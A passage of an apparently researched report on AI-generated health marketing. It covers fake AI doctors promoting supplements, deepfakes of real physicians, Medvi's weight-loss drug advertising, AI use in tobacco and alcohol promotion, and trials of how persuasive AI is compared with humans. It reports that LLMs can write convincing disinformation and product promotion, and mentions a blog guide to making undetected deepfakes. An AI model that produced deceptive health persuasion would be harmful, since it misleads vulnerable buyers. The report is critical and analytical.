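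On 13 February 2026, Ambrosia recalled certain lots of Rosabella capsules containing powdered moringa, a plant sold as a health food, because of possible contamination with *Salmonella*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) reported that the strain resisted all the antibiotics doctors commonly use against such infections. CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026) gives a final count of ten people infected in eight states. The Washington State Department of Health's *2026 Extensively Drug-Resistant Salmonella Multistate Outbreak linked to Moringa Powder Capsules* (2026) reports three hospitalizations and no deaths.

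Pamela Wundrow, a 71-year-old with an autoimmune condition, ordered moringa after seeing Facebook advertisements about its health effects and later learned of the contamination. *The Council for Responsible Nutrition Responds to NYT's AI Wellness Influencer Investigation* (McEvoy, 2026) recounts her case, which the New York Times had reported that July. Her purchase shows that people with serious illnesses may respond to such advertisements. The recall also shows that a supplement with no proven benefit can do physical harm. The advertising did not contaminate the capsules, however, and a buyer who had responded to an honest advertisement by a human presenter would have run the same risk.

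### How many accounts there are

The same New York Times investigation examined hundreds of social media advertisements for supplements. Many seemed to target older women, according to the newspaper's summary in beSpacific's *The Fake Influencers Selling Wellness on Your Feed*. Some presenters appeared as physicians or practitioners of traditional Eastern medicine, in fake offices with fake credentials on the walls. American flags and suburban settings recurred across the advertisements. One advertisement claimed that a herbal supplement treated kidney disease better than medication.

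The largest count of such accounts was on Facebook. *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), an investigation published in September by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, identified 232 Facebook profiles and pages giving supposed health advice in English and Spanish. Together they had more than 81.5 million followers. About 84 of them (36.2 per cent) published videos with AI-generated characters posing as doctors, while others featured supposed grandparents and healers.

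Maldita.es examined 29 Spanish-language accounts whose profile pictures seemed to show doctors. All 29 had published misinformation about illness, and 41 per cent had published unsupported claims about cancer, for example that coffee can stop it or that turmeric can destroy colon tumours. The accounts sent followers to other websites to buy supplements, guides and books. An English-language account and a Spanish-language one led to the same €29.59 supplement on Amazon, which supposedly supported "adaptability, energy and concentration".

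The sales method can be simple. In one video, a "Dr Alejandro Gómez" claimed that four fruits starve cancer cells and told viewers to comment "NATURAL" if they wanted an e-book. Many did, and one thanked him for his advice. There is no evidence that the claim is true or that the doctor exists, and the video carried a hidden watermark that Google's AI tools add to what they generate.

The total of 81.5 million followers doesn't measure how many people these accounts reached, because someone who follows five of them is counted five times and many followers never see a given post. The accounts average about 350,000 followers each, yet the video about cancer-starving fruit had just over 19,000 views. Both investigations' counts are minimums, and they can't show what share of online health content is AI-generated because both teams looked specifically for AI-made presenters.

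### Faking real doctors

Other sellers use deepfakes of real doctors and academics. *Revealed* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes one case. In August 2025 a colleague told David Taylor-Robinson, a University of Liverpool professor who specialises in children's public health, that he was on TikTok. Someone had altered footage of a conference talk so that he seemed to discuss "thermometer leg", a supposed menopause symptom in which a woman who is too hot at night sticks one leg out from under the blanket. The fake professor then recommended a probiotic from Wellness Nest, a US supplement company, and mentioned a link in his profile.

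The same account had posted eight videos imitating Duncan Selbie, the former head of Public Health England, apparently based on a talk at the same conference. Selbie called the imitation "amazing" and its content total nonsense. Full Fact also found apparent deepfakes of prominent doctors and academics, including the late British celebrity doctor Michael Mosley, on Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube.

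People who are impersonated can complain to the platform, but in this case complaints achieved little. TikTok first told the university that the videos broke no rules. After Taylor-Robinson and his children reported them, it decided that they did break its rules, but it limited their visibility instead of deleting them. It banned the account only after Full Fact wrote to it on 24 September, more than six weeks after Taylor-Robinson learned of the videos. By then the thermometer leg video had more than 365,000 views. TikTok blamed a moderation error.

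Some viewers clearly took the video seriously. One commented, "Exactly what I'm going through," and another wrote that the products sounded worth trying but expensive. The comments do not show that anyone bought the probiotic.

Wellness Nest said that the deepfake accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it and that it had never used AI-generated content. The company runs an affiliate programme whose rules forbid exaggerated health claims, but it says its team is too small to monitor affiliates around the world. Some of the links on the accounts contained what looked like referral codes, which identify whom to pay for a sale. Full Fact could not establish whether the codes belonged to the programme. It also found a blog that explained how to earn money from Wellness Nest by making deepfakes, with guides to choosing whom to impersonate and avoiding detection. The company did not answer questions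 about the blog.

Some impersonators do not sell anything, at least at first. Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026) describes 18 English-language TikTok accounts with AI-generated doctors, which fact-checkers found within a few hours by searching for "doctor advice". Several imitated real people, including Paul Zalzal and Brad Weening, two orthopaedic surgeons who host a podcast. Most of the accounts had hundreds of thousands of followers, and some videos had millions of views, but few openly promoted a product.

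The account owners could also earn money in other ways. TikTok pays some creators for popular videos longer than a minute if their accounts have at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the previous 30 days. Several of the accounts had far more followers than that, and the videos Science Feedback analysed were long enough to qualify. An owner can also sell a popular account to someone who wants a ready-made audience. Science Feedback did not establish that any of these owners had been paid, so the motive is an inference.

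After Science Feedback shared its list of accounts, TikTok removed those that broke its impersonation rule. It also said it had found 99.3 per cent of the rule-breaking content it removed in the third quarter of 2025 before anyone reported it. That percentage covers only what TikTok removed, so it would not be lowered by a fake surgeon whom its moderators never noticed.

Sellers can also use an institution's reputation. Full Fact's *Fake AI doctors endorse weight loss patches on social media* describes Facebook videos in which invented doctors appear to work at Guy's and St Thomas', two well-known London hospitals, and to have lost a lot of weight with a patch. Britain's National Health Service does not recommend such patches as a safe or effective treatment for obesity. Garbled lettering, including a misspelt sign for a hospital wing, showed that the videos were AI-generated, but better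 video generators make fewer such mistakes.

A fake news broadcast similarly relies on people's trust in a broadcaster. Google's image tool produced a fake CNN report on vaccines and autism for NewsGuard, which shows how easily anyone can now make one. A seller can also gain some of this trust by displaying a row of newspaper logos, as Medvi did.

### Medvi and weight-loss drugs

Medvi sells GLP-1 drugs, which include Ozempic and Wegovy. Its sales are better documented than Rosabella's because the New York Times examined its accounts. The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion company* (2026) reprints the Times's admiring profile of Matthew Gallagher, who started the company from his house in Los Angeles with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools. He used ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to help build the website, and Midjourney and Runway to make pictures and videos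 for the site and its advertisements. Two outside companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, supplied the doctors, pharmacies and shipping.

Medvi opened in September 2024 and gained 300 customers in its first month. By the end of 2025 it had 250,000, with annual sales of $401 million and a net profit of $65 million. Gallagher's only employee was his brother, though he also used contractors and advertising agencies. The headline figure of $1.8 billion is projected sales for 2026. Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* objects that it is not a valuation, since no investor or buyer has priced the company.

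The profile mentioned that Medvi's first website had used altered before-and-after photographs and the logos of news organisations that had not covered it. It described these as "shortcuts" that Gallagher had since fixed. Maggie Harrison Dupré, a reporter at the technology site Futurism who had investigated the company in 2025, disagreed in *Why Is the New York Times Laundering the Reputation of a Sleazy AI Startup*. She traced the pictures of one supposed customer, "Michael P", to a Reddit user who had lost weight in the mid-2010s after giving up alcohol. Medvi's site showed his body with a different face. One of the doctors on the site told her he had nothing to do with the company.

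In March 2026, nearly a year after the supposed repair, the site again showed a Michael P, a Sandra K and a Melissa C, but the people looked completely different. The new Sandra's fingers merged with her phone, a common fault in AI-generated pictures.

*The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026) reports that a search for "medvi" in Meta's public advertising library on 3 April returned more than 5,000 active advertisements. Many ran under the names of apparently invented physicians, among them a "Professor Albust Dongledore", and different personas read identical scripts. The count includes every search result, so the number of advertisements with fake doctors is smaller, and unknown. After Business Insider questioned Gallagher, the total fell to about 2,800.

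Gallagher blamed affiliates, who he said accounted for "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising. The company said in a statement that it had only recently learned of ads with what might be AI-generated doctors, and that it now prohibited them. But its website already carried small print warning that people in its ads "may be actors or AI portraying doctors". Buntz notes that Gallagher had publicly compared the fake doctors to stock photographs days before the statement.

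The FDA had also sent Medvi a warning letter on 20 February 2026, six weeks before the profile appeared. It was one of 30 letters that the agency sent to telehealth companies that day and, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding*, made public on 3 March. Medvi sold compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves and the FDA does not approve. The agency objected that Medvi's name on pictures of the vials wrongly suggested that Medvi made the drugs, and that phrases such as "Same active ingredient as Wegovy and Ozempic" falsely implied FDA approval. These objections concern the drugs, so the letter is not evidence that the FDA had acted against AI-made doctors.

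Medvi says it never received an FDA letter. It says the website in question, medvi.io, belonged to an affiliate using outdated copy, and that its own site is medvi.org. The FDA addressed the letter to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi". Dupré reports in *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients* that medvi.org showed the same kind of branded bottles in December 2025, the month the FDA found the violations on medvi.io. Medvi did not tell her who the affiliate was or when it took over the site.

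Ads with fake patients can sell a medicine that probably works or a pill with no evidence behind it, and buyers cannot tell which from the video. Semaglutide, the active ingredient in Wegovy, is an effective weight-loss medicine, and a compounded injection may work too, although the FDA has not checked it. Medvi also promoted tirzepatide tablets. Tirzepatide has FDA approval for weight loss as an injection, but no published human data show that a tablet has any effect. In November 2025 a customer who says they bought the tablets through Medvi sued OpenLoop and a pharmacy, calling the tablets "modern-day snake oil". Medvi is not a defendant.

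### The platforms' own tools

Social media companies host these advertisements and also provide tools for making them. The Irish Examiner's *Fake AI-generated ads are on the rise* reports that TikTok is helping to create AI-generated advertisements for fake health products, and that such advertisements remain rampant on the platform despite its policies against deception. Chang edited his liver video in CapCut, which is made by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, but he generated the people and the voice with other companies' products.

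Courts may treat a platform that only displays a seller's video differently from one whose software wrote the script or generated the doctor. In a US case called *Bouck*, a judge let plaintiffs proceed with the argument that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful advertisements, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). The judge has not ruled on whether the facts support the argument.

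Platforms also earn money from advertisers who break their rules. Meta projected that a tenth of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods, according to a Reuters report that Buntz cites. The estimate is not specific to health or AI, but it suggests that strict enforcement would cost Meta substantial revenue.

### What the sales figures show

People bought these products. Medvi's $401 million in sales, about $1,600 for each of its 250,000 customers, is the most reliable figure because reporters saw the company's financial accounts. The only evidence of Rosabella's sales comes from boasts about commissions and views. Neither company's figures show how many customers responded to an AI-made doctor and how many came through a search engine, a friend or an ordinary advertisement.

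Medvi also had advantages unrelated to its presenters. It opened when many Americans wanted cheap GLP-1 drugs without visiting a doctor's office, and it charged as little as $179 for the first month, in line with competitors. Customers were evidently also willing to buy such drugs online from a conventionally staffed company. Hims & Hers, an older rival with 2,442 employees and a wider range of products, had revenue of $2.4 billion in 2025, about six times Medvi's sales.

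Medvi kept 16.2 per cent of its sales as net profit, compared with 5.5 per cent at Hims. AI may well have lowered Medvi's costs by replacing designers, copywriters and customer service staff. But Medvi also outsourced its medical work to partners, so the two businesses differ in too many ways for the gap to show how much money AI saved, let alone how well it persuaded customers.

Human presenters can also mislead buyers. McEvoy describes an analysis of 105 supplements that German influencers promoted on Instagram. None of the influencers warned about overdoses or interactions with other drugs, and the researchers judged that just over half of the product names suggested exaggerated or false effects. The Council for Responsible Nutrition, a supplement trade body, argues that fake experts and illegal disease claims existed before AI made them easier to produce. The council has an interest in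 blaming a few bad sellers, but the long history of doctors in cigarette advertising supports its argument.

Researchers have run controlled tests of AI advertising, but nobody has published one for these campaigns. To isolate the effect of an AI presenter, a seller would have to show one group of people an AI doctor reading a script, show a similar group a human actor reading the same script, and compare orders. Suppose that 1,000 people order a supplement after watching the AI doctor, and that 900 of them would have ordered it from the actor. The AI doctor's persuasiveness would then account for only 100 orders. But if the seller could not have afforded the actor, all 1,000 orders might depend on AI, because there would have been no video without it.

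## Is AI used to market tobacco, vapes, alcohol and unhealthy food?

Some vodka and biscuit makers openly use generative AI in their advertising. Nobody appears to have publicly identified an AI-made campaign for a named brand of cigarettes, vapes or nicotine pouches, although researchers have used GPT-4 to write 2,000 tweets promoting tobacco and vaping. The claim that AI makes the marketing of these products more dangerous is therefore still an inference. Tobacco companies recruited smokers through marketing long before AI and already had enough copywriters, so AI's ability to write advertisements may add little.

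### Vodka and biscuits

The clearest example for alcohol is a 30-second advertisement for Svedka vodka, made for the Super Bowl in February 2026. It shows a humanoid woman and her muscular male companion dancing in a club with bottles in their hands. Semafor's *AI-generated ads hit the Super Bowl* (2026) calls it the first mostly AI-generated advertisement to air during the game and reports that its makers developed it almost entirely by prompting AI models. Svedka worked with the AI studio Silverside AI and built the advertisement around the brand's robot mascot (Fortune, 2026).

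Svedka's chief marketing officer, Sara Saunders, said the aim was to start a conversation, not to save time or money. Her explanation is believable because a company that can buy Super Bowl airtime can also afford a film crew.

Mondelez, which makes Oreo biscuits, has promoted Chips Ahoy biscuits and Milka chocolate using a generative AI tool it developed with the advertising group Publicis and the consultancy Accenture, according to KSL's *Oreo-maker Mondelez to use new generative AI tool to slash marketing costs*. The company says the tool can cut the cost of producing marketing content by 30 to 50 per cent. Retail Systems' *Mondelez to deploy Generative AI for ads as marketing costs fall* quotes Mondelez executive Jon Halvorson as saying traditional animation costs "hundreds of thousands" and the new method "orders of magnitude" less. Mondelez planned short television advertisements for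 the 2026 holiday season.

Mondelez has invested more than $40 million in the tool. At those rates of saving, the tool must replace between $80 million and $133 million of conventional content to break even. The percentages are the company's own estimates of savings on making advertisements. Mondelez could keep the savings as profit, which would not affect what people eat, or spend them on showing more advertisements to more people.

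Biscuits are less clearly unhealthy than vodka, and much less clearly so than cigarettes. An occasional Oreo does no harm, so whether biscuit advertising affects health depends on whether it gets people to eat more biscuits or just switch brands.

### The missing tobacco campaign

The lack of an identified AI campaign for nicotine is weak evidence that none exists. Unlike Svedka, a tobacco company has little reason to publicise its use of AI, and a good AI-generated picture of a vape on a beach looks like a photograph. A small vape shop could use AI to write every caption it posts without anyone noticing.

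A nicotine brand could also use a virtual influencer, a computer-generated endorser whose appearance, speech and life story its owner controls. *Persuasive differences between human and virtual influencers in health supplement advertising* lists advantages for brands, including constant availability, lower cost and less risk of embarrassment. Rozy, a virtual influencer created by a South Korean startup, has promoted health supplements. No published study appears to document a virtual influencer promoting cigarettes or vapes. Svedka's mascot is similar, but she is plainly a robot, so viewers are unlikely to mistake her for a real customer.

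Using virtual influencers would let tobacco companies avoid scrutiny of their models' real ages. In 2019 Philip Morris International halted a Russian social media campaign for IQOS, its heated tobacco product, after Reuters revealed that it used young influencers, including one aged 21. Tobacco Tactics' *Social Media* notes that the company's own policy forbids models who are, or appear to be, under 25. A virtual influencer has no birth date for a reporter to check, so people could only dispute how old it looks.

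One case that headlines have linked to AI and vapes involved lobbying rather than marketing, and probably didn't require generative AI. In October 2023 the British government held a public consultation on smoking and youth vaping. The health department classed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses (76 per cent) as fraudulent. BMJ Group's *3 out of 4 responses to UK smoke-free generation consultation* (2026) attributes the fraudulent responses to AI bots. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), a summary of the same research by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, calls them automated and does not mention generative AI.

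Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that the fake responses were entirely multiple-choice and that all but two answered only three questions. A short script can submit 90,000 responses like these without an LLM. Nearly all of them opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If the department had counted them, 81.3 per cent of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, whereas 79.6 per cent of valid respondents supported them. The department excluded the fake responses, and the ban went ahead.

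Maani and Gilmore could not independently check the department's classification, or establish who sent the responses and whether a company paid for them. The department said that such responses were often duplicates, sent at high frequency from a small number of internet addresses. An LLM could help a future campaign avoid duplicates by writing thousands of different free-text answers. But organised campaigns do not need AI to flood a consultation. They accounted for 665,989 of the 668,433 responses to an earlier British consultation on plain cigarette packaging.

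### What GPT-4 wrote for researchers

The best demonstration that an LLM can write tobacco promotion comes from research on detecting it. In *Enhancing sentiment and intent analysis in public health*, Elmitwalli, Mehegan and colleagues (2024) wanted to train a small language model to sort tweets by their attitude to tobacco and e-cigarettes. To get enough labelled examples, they had GPT-4 write 9,000 tweets, including 1,000 that were pro-tobacco and 1,000 that were pro-e-cigarette. The rest were opposed, neutral or sorted by emotional tone.

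The researchers used plain instructions and did not try to get around safeguards. In separate prompts, they asked for tweets presenting tobacco use as a personal choice or an enjoyable habit, tweets in which tobacco products help people connect, and success stories about smokers who had switched to vaping and improved their health. Such a story need not contain a false medical claim, since a smoker who switches completely may well benefit, but the smokers in these tweets are invented.

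Tobacco control specialists then scored a random sample for relevance, authentic language, factual accuracy and faithfulness to the intended attitude. Each tweet needed at least four out of five on every measure. About 15 per cent of the sample needed small edits or replacement, which suggests the specialists found most of the tweets realistic without changes.

They judged realism rather than persuasiveness, and they had few genuine examples for comparison. Of the 207 real tweets that the team labelled by attitude to tobacco, all posted around an international tobacco control conference, only nine were pro-tobacco. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could produce plausible promotional tweets in bulk, much as image generators produced most of the healthy-looking vapers that Chu and colleagues requested. It did not measure how often newer models refuse such requests.

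GPT-4 wrote an equal number of anti-tobacco tweets for the same project. Health agencies can use these tools too, for example to make anti-vaping advertisements.

### Industry material in chatbot answers

STOP's *Big Tobacco May Be Influencing AI-Generated Content Online* explains how tobacco companies might reach chatbot users without generating any advertising. STOP is a watchdog that campaigns against the tobacco industry, so it is not a neutral source.

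For decades, companies have paid for research, issued corporate statements and placed sponsored articles that resemble journalism. LLMs may be trained on this material, and chatbots with web search can retrieve more of it. Readers cannot always tell who funded a study, and chatbots may also fail to identify the funder. A chatbot might therefore tell a smoker that a product carries "reduced risk" without mentioning the remaining harms or who funded the claim.

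The Australian reference chapter *Advertising and promotion of e-cigarettes* (Greenhalgh, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019, since updated) describes a 2020 report that Philip Morris International had paid News Corp Australia tens of thousands of dollars for four online articles designed to look like science features. Whether any chatbot has drawn on those articles is unknown.

STOP describes the danger mostly as something that "may" or "could" happen, and it doesn't trace any chatbot answer to an industry source. It also suggests that companies may be increasing their presence on Reddit because AI developers value the site's apparently authentic discussions. The supporting research found that posts about nicotine pouches increased between 2019 and 2021 and that more than half were positive. ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022, so whoever wrote those posts was probably not trying to influence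 chatbots. STOP acknowledges that an industry link is difficult to prove. Researchers could test the broader claim by asking several chatbots the same hundred questions about nicotine pouches, then checking who funded the sources behind each answer and whether the chatbot disclosed that funding.

STOP also describes Tobacco Titan, an LLM for the tobacco trade that a Canadian company called GenAI is reportedly developing. It would give companies and consumers information about products and regulations, along with "health and safety insights", and recommend new flavours, brands and accessories. Like a shop assistant, it could steer customers towards a purchase while answering their questions. The two OpenAI models that recommended a payday lender in every trial show that an LLM can do this for another harmful product. There is no evidence yet that Tobacco Titan has led anyone to buy cigarettes.

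### Does ordinary marketing recruit users?

Evidence suggests that tobacco advertising leads people to start smoking, rather than only moving existing smokers between brands, so better AI advertising could affect public health. Greenhalgh and colleagues summarise a large body of research as showing that exposure to tobacco marketing, and to other portrayals of smoking in popular culture, causes people to take up smoking. Tobacco Tactics cites a 2011 review by Lovato, Watts and Stead for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of health research, that linked exposure to tobacco advertising with an increased risk of starting to smoke.

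A one-off survey can't show whether teenagers saw the advertisements before or after they started smoking. A cohort study follows the same people over time, so it can show that they saw the advertisements first. But it can't fully rule out that some teenagers were already drawn to smoking and paid more attention to the advertisements for that reason.

Similar research on social media, cited by Tobacco Tactics, found that seeing tobacco use there predicts later use more strongly than seeing it on television or in films. These studies cover all depictions of tobacco use, including photos posted by friends. They are good evidence that such images matter, but they do not isolate the effect of company advertising.

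Evidence on e-cigarettes suggests the same, but less conclusively. In a survey of adolescents and young adults in Australia, China, India and the UK, all of which restrict e-cigarette advertising, 85 per cent had seen such advertising. Greenhalgh and colleagues report that respondents with more exposure were more likely to vape. The link could run in either direction, because people who vape follow vape shops and search for flavours, and platforms then show them more of the same. A small Australian survey also found more exposure among vapers, although almost a third of non-users had seen e-cigarette advertisements on social media.

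JUUL's history illustrates how difficult it is to separate the effect of marketing from the appeal of the product. The company recruited thousands of online influencers to reach teenagers, according to an investigation that Greenhalgh and colleagues describe. By late 2018, JUUL held more than 70 per cent of the US e-cigarette market (Han, Lempert and colleagues, 2024, *Concerns Over Vuse e-Cigarette Digital Marketing and Implications for Public Health Regulation*). But young people who try vaping often cite sweet flavours and curiosity as reasons, and low prices also help. The influencers probably contributed to JUUL's growth, but its market share does not measure how much.

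Tobacco research does not establish whether advertising makes people consume more food or alcohol. A Chips Ahoy advertisement may lead a child to eat an extra biscuit, or it may only lead the child to ask for that brand instead of another, which would not change the child's diet. Smoking can also become an addiction, so an advertisement that persuades someone to start can have a much longer effect than one that sells a packet of biscuits.

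### Reaching young people on Instagram

Tobacco brands already reach young people on Instagram despite the platform's restrictions. *Evaluating policy compliance among leading tobacco brands on Instagram* (*Tobacco Control*, 2026) covers 1,654 posts from October 2022 to September 2024, drawn from the main pages and tagged sections of six brands: Vuse, Lost Mary, ZYN, Velo, Lucky Strike and Winston. The researchers coded each post for compliance with Instagram's rules and those of two US regulators, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the FDA.

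To test the age checks, one researcher opened an account for a fictitious user under 21 and tried to view every post. The researcher could see 772 of them (47 per cent) without any age verification, BMJ Group reports. All 772 came from two of the six brands, Lucky Strike and Lost Mary. Lost Mary's posts feature flavoured products and bright colours, which may appeal to young people.

Instagram also prohibits posts that link to tobacco sales, yet 1,148 posts (69 per cent) led to commercial tobacco websites. Influencers or celebrities appeared in 317 posts, and 132 of those did not disclose a financial relationship with the brand. The researchers could not confirm payment in each case, so some of the 132 may have had nothing to disclose. Only 15 posts made unsubstantiated health claims, so a fact-checker would have found almost nothing to correct, even though the posts routinely broke other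 rules.

The influencer posts were the most popular, with an average of only 115 likes, though far more people see a post than like it. *#SponsoredByBigTobacco* (2023), a report by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, counts more than 3.4 billion views of social media content promoting Velo, Vuse and IQOS. It puts the audience at over 385 million people, including 16 million under 18. The group campaigns against the industry, and its worldwide total for three brands cannot be compared with the average number of likes per post. Both sources describe methods that work without AI, such as an account with no age check, a link to a shop and a popular person holding the product.

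### What AI might add

AI could make it much cheaper to tailor such marketing to different groups. WHO's *Exposing marketing tactics and strategies driving the global growth of nicotine pouches* (2026) describes companies aiming apparently contradictory messages at different groups. A company may promote a pouch brand alongside its best-known cigarettes, while other pouch advertisements promise "goodbye smoke smell". Companies also promote the same pouch as a source of energy for tired people and a way for stressed people to relax. Generative AI could produce a version for each of these groups in every language. Supplement sellers already match an AI presenter's age to the buyer's.

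Advertisers might also become harder to trace. The influencers in the Instagram study were mostly real people whom a regulator could contact, and journalists have exposed several tobacco campaigns by identifying the influencers involved. If an affiliate promotes vapes through invented people, regulators and journalists have no influencers to contact. Rosabella's parent company is already arguing in court that it did not bring about the videos that outsiders posted. But regulators and campaigners can use AI too. STOP mentions Canary, an AI-assisted system that monitors social media for tobacco marketing, and such systems may find suspicious accounts faster than people can.

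As with fake cures, cheap content probably helps small sellers most. Greenhalgh and colleagues describe individuals who sell vapes through social media even where this is illegal. Some hide the devices in cosmetics sets so that parents will not notice the delivery.

Large companies' marketing is probably not limited by how much they can write. Han and colleagues collected every post between October 2019 and February 2022 from the official US Instagram and Facebook accounts of Vuse, one of the most popular e-cigarettes in the United States. After removing duplicates, they had 439 posts over 28 months, or about one every two days, which a single copywriter could have written. Three-fifths of the posts offered discounts, events or other incentives. AI can describe these incentives, but someone still has to pay for them.

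The industry's spending also suggests that creative work is a minor cost. Major US e-cigarette manufacturers reported the following marketing expenditure to the FTC for 2021, as summarised by Greenhalgh and colleagues:

| Type of spending | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Price discounts and allowances to retailers and wholesalers | about $533 million | 62% |
| Advertising in shops | $96 million | 11% |
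| Samples | $59 million | 7% |
| Digital advertising, including social media and company websites | $24 million | 3% |
| Everything else | about $147 million | 17% |
| Total | $859 million | 100% |

If AI had halved the digital budget, the manufacturers would have saved $12 million, or 1.4 per cent of the total. The table is an imperfect guide to influence, because social media reaches many people for little money and the figures leave out small sellers. But a company that spends more than half a billion dollars on discounts and allowances evidently thinks price and shelf space matter a great deal.

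Reaching an audience is harder to automate than writing marketing content. Philip Morris International used more than 600 influencers for a Marlboro campaign that drew over 47 million views, or about 78,000 per influencer. Those influencers already had followers, while an AI persona has to start from none. It can still gain a large following. Melanskia, an invented Amish woman who promotes a supplement drink, has 300,000 followers. Customers may also promote a product unpaid. By August 2020, TikTok videos tagged #juulgang had 548.9 million views, even though JUUL had no official account there.

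Advertising bans limit companies too, but more in shops than online. Greenhalgh and colleagues report that young people's exposure to e-cigarette marketing tends to follow national rules in shops, but not on websites and social media. In one Australian experiment, Facebook approved mock e-cigarette advertisements aimed at 13- to 17-year-olds, against its own policy. Where enforcement is this weak, a ban does little to limit any extra material that AI produces. The main remaining limit is then the number of posts teenagers have time to see.

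The evidence so far suggests that AI adds only modestly to big brands' marketing, but the question remains open for small sellers. To settle it, researchers would need to track which advertisements teenagers see and whether they start vaping, comparing sellers that adopt AI at different times but have the same budgets and advertising rules. If a seller posts ten times as many advertisements but teenagers see no more of them and no more teenagers start vaping, then the work of writing advertisements was not what limited the seller's marketing. AI would have added something copywriters did not if teenagers saw more advertisements, or if they saw the same number but more of those who saw the tailored versions took up vaping.

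## Are AI-written health messages more convincing than human ones?

AI-written health messages are sometimes more convincing than human ones, but usually not by much. In the health trials that compared the two, AI-written messages mostly did as well as or somewhat better than material from experts and health agencies. Nearly all of those messages were accurate and meant to help. Recent LLMs have a clearer lead in long text conversations about politics, where they shift people's opinions more than champion debaters do. Experiments outside health suggest that many LLMs can talk people into false beliefs roughly as well as they can talk them out of them, so readers will not necessarily reject a false health message.

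### GPT-3's tweets

In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) showed 697 people true and false tweets on topics such as vaccine safety, homeopathy for cancer and the flat Earth. Twitter users wrote some of the tweets, and GPT-3, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2020, wrote the rest. Respondents judged whether each tweet was true and whether a person or an AI had written it.

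| | Written by Twitter users | Written by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| True tweets that respondents judged true | 72% | 84% |
| False tweets that respondents judged true | 8% | 11% |

GPT-3's false tweets fooled people slightly more often than real users' false tweets did, by three tweets in every hundred. People also recognised GPT-3's true tweets as true more often, and that gap was four times as large. They judged those true tweets faster too, in an average of 21 seconds rather than 29, so GPT-3's writing may have been clearer. Respondents could not tell the two sources apart, and took 63 per cent of the tweets from each to be human.

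A gap of three points could easily depend on the choice of tweets. The researchers found the human tweets by searching Twitter, and they used GPT-3's false tweets only when it had produced what they asked for, which it did for 80 of 102 requests. False tweets by more skilful human writers might have closed the gap. Respondents also knew they were taking a quiz about true and false information, which probably made them more suspicious than someone scrolling through a feed. The quiz also did not measure persuasion, since a person who already trusts vaccines can mark a pro-vaccine tweet as true without changing their mind.

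### From a tie to a lead

Later studies measured changes in opinion, and at first they found LLMs and people about equally persuasive. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 results from seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference between LLMs and people was 0.02 standard deviations (Hedges' g), which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread, so if it were 25 points on a 100-point scale, the difference would be half a point.

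One of the seven studies, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, found GPT-3's propaganda nearly as persuasive as the original. Among people who read no article, 24.4 per cent agreed with the propaganda's claim, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version.

The 12 results behind this average differ considerably. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76 per cent of the variation between them reflects real differences rather than chance, so LLMs were probably more persuasive than people in some settings and less persuasive in others. The model, the subject and the format (one message or a conversation) together seemed to explain most of that variation, but 12 results are too few to show which of these three factors mattered.

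Only four of the 12 results were about health, and they came from two studies with 1,979 participants. Both studies used GPT-3 or GPT-4, which are now old. The study of pro-vaccination messages asked readers how effective the messages seemed, which is easier to measure than whether readers changed their minds but is weaker evidence of persuasion.

The meta-analysis covered research up to May 2025. Newer models have since been more persuasive than humans in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran almost 19,000 text conversations, most of them testing how far AI and human persuaders could move people's views on UK policy. AI beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 percentage points on a 100-point scale of agreement, although the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and could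 win up to £1,000. It beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points.

AI was also better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This would matter little to a seller who needs one purchase today, but a campaign against a vaccine that children receive over several years might have to keep repeating its messages. Giving away part of a small bonus is also easier than booking a colonoscopy, so the size of AI's lead may be different for medical decisions.

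### Trials of health messages

Health researchers have mostly tested messages that a health agency would endorse. The results vary with the behaviour the messages target and with what the AI-written messages are compared with.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements* (Leung, Sun and colleagues, 2025) asked 614 people in Australia aged 16 to 25 to rate 50 anti-vaping advertisements. Half came from official bodies such as the World Health Organization, with the logos removed, and the researchers made the other half with Claude 3 and Midjourney. The AI-made advertisements scored 0.09 to 0.18 points better on four of the five seven-point ratings, including how convincing they were.

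The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of less than half a point would not be meaningful, so by their own standard the AI-made and human-made advertisements did equally well. An advertisement's theme mattered more than who had made it. Advertisements about addiction, for example, scored 0.32 to 0.45 points higher than those about social norms. The AI also had plenty of human help. Young people criticised a first batch of 100 advertisements and then a second of 25, and a researcher combined the words and pictures by hand. Participants rated the advertisements, but the researchers did not track whether they vaped less afterwards.

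Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, compared AI with expert writing more directly. They recruited 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never had screening for bowel cancer and assigned them at random to one of four groups:

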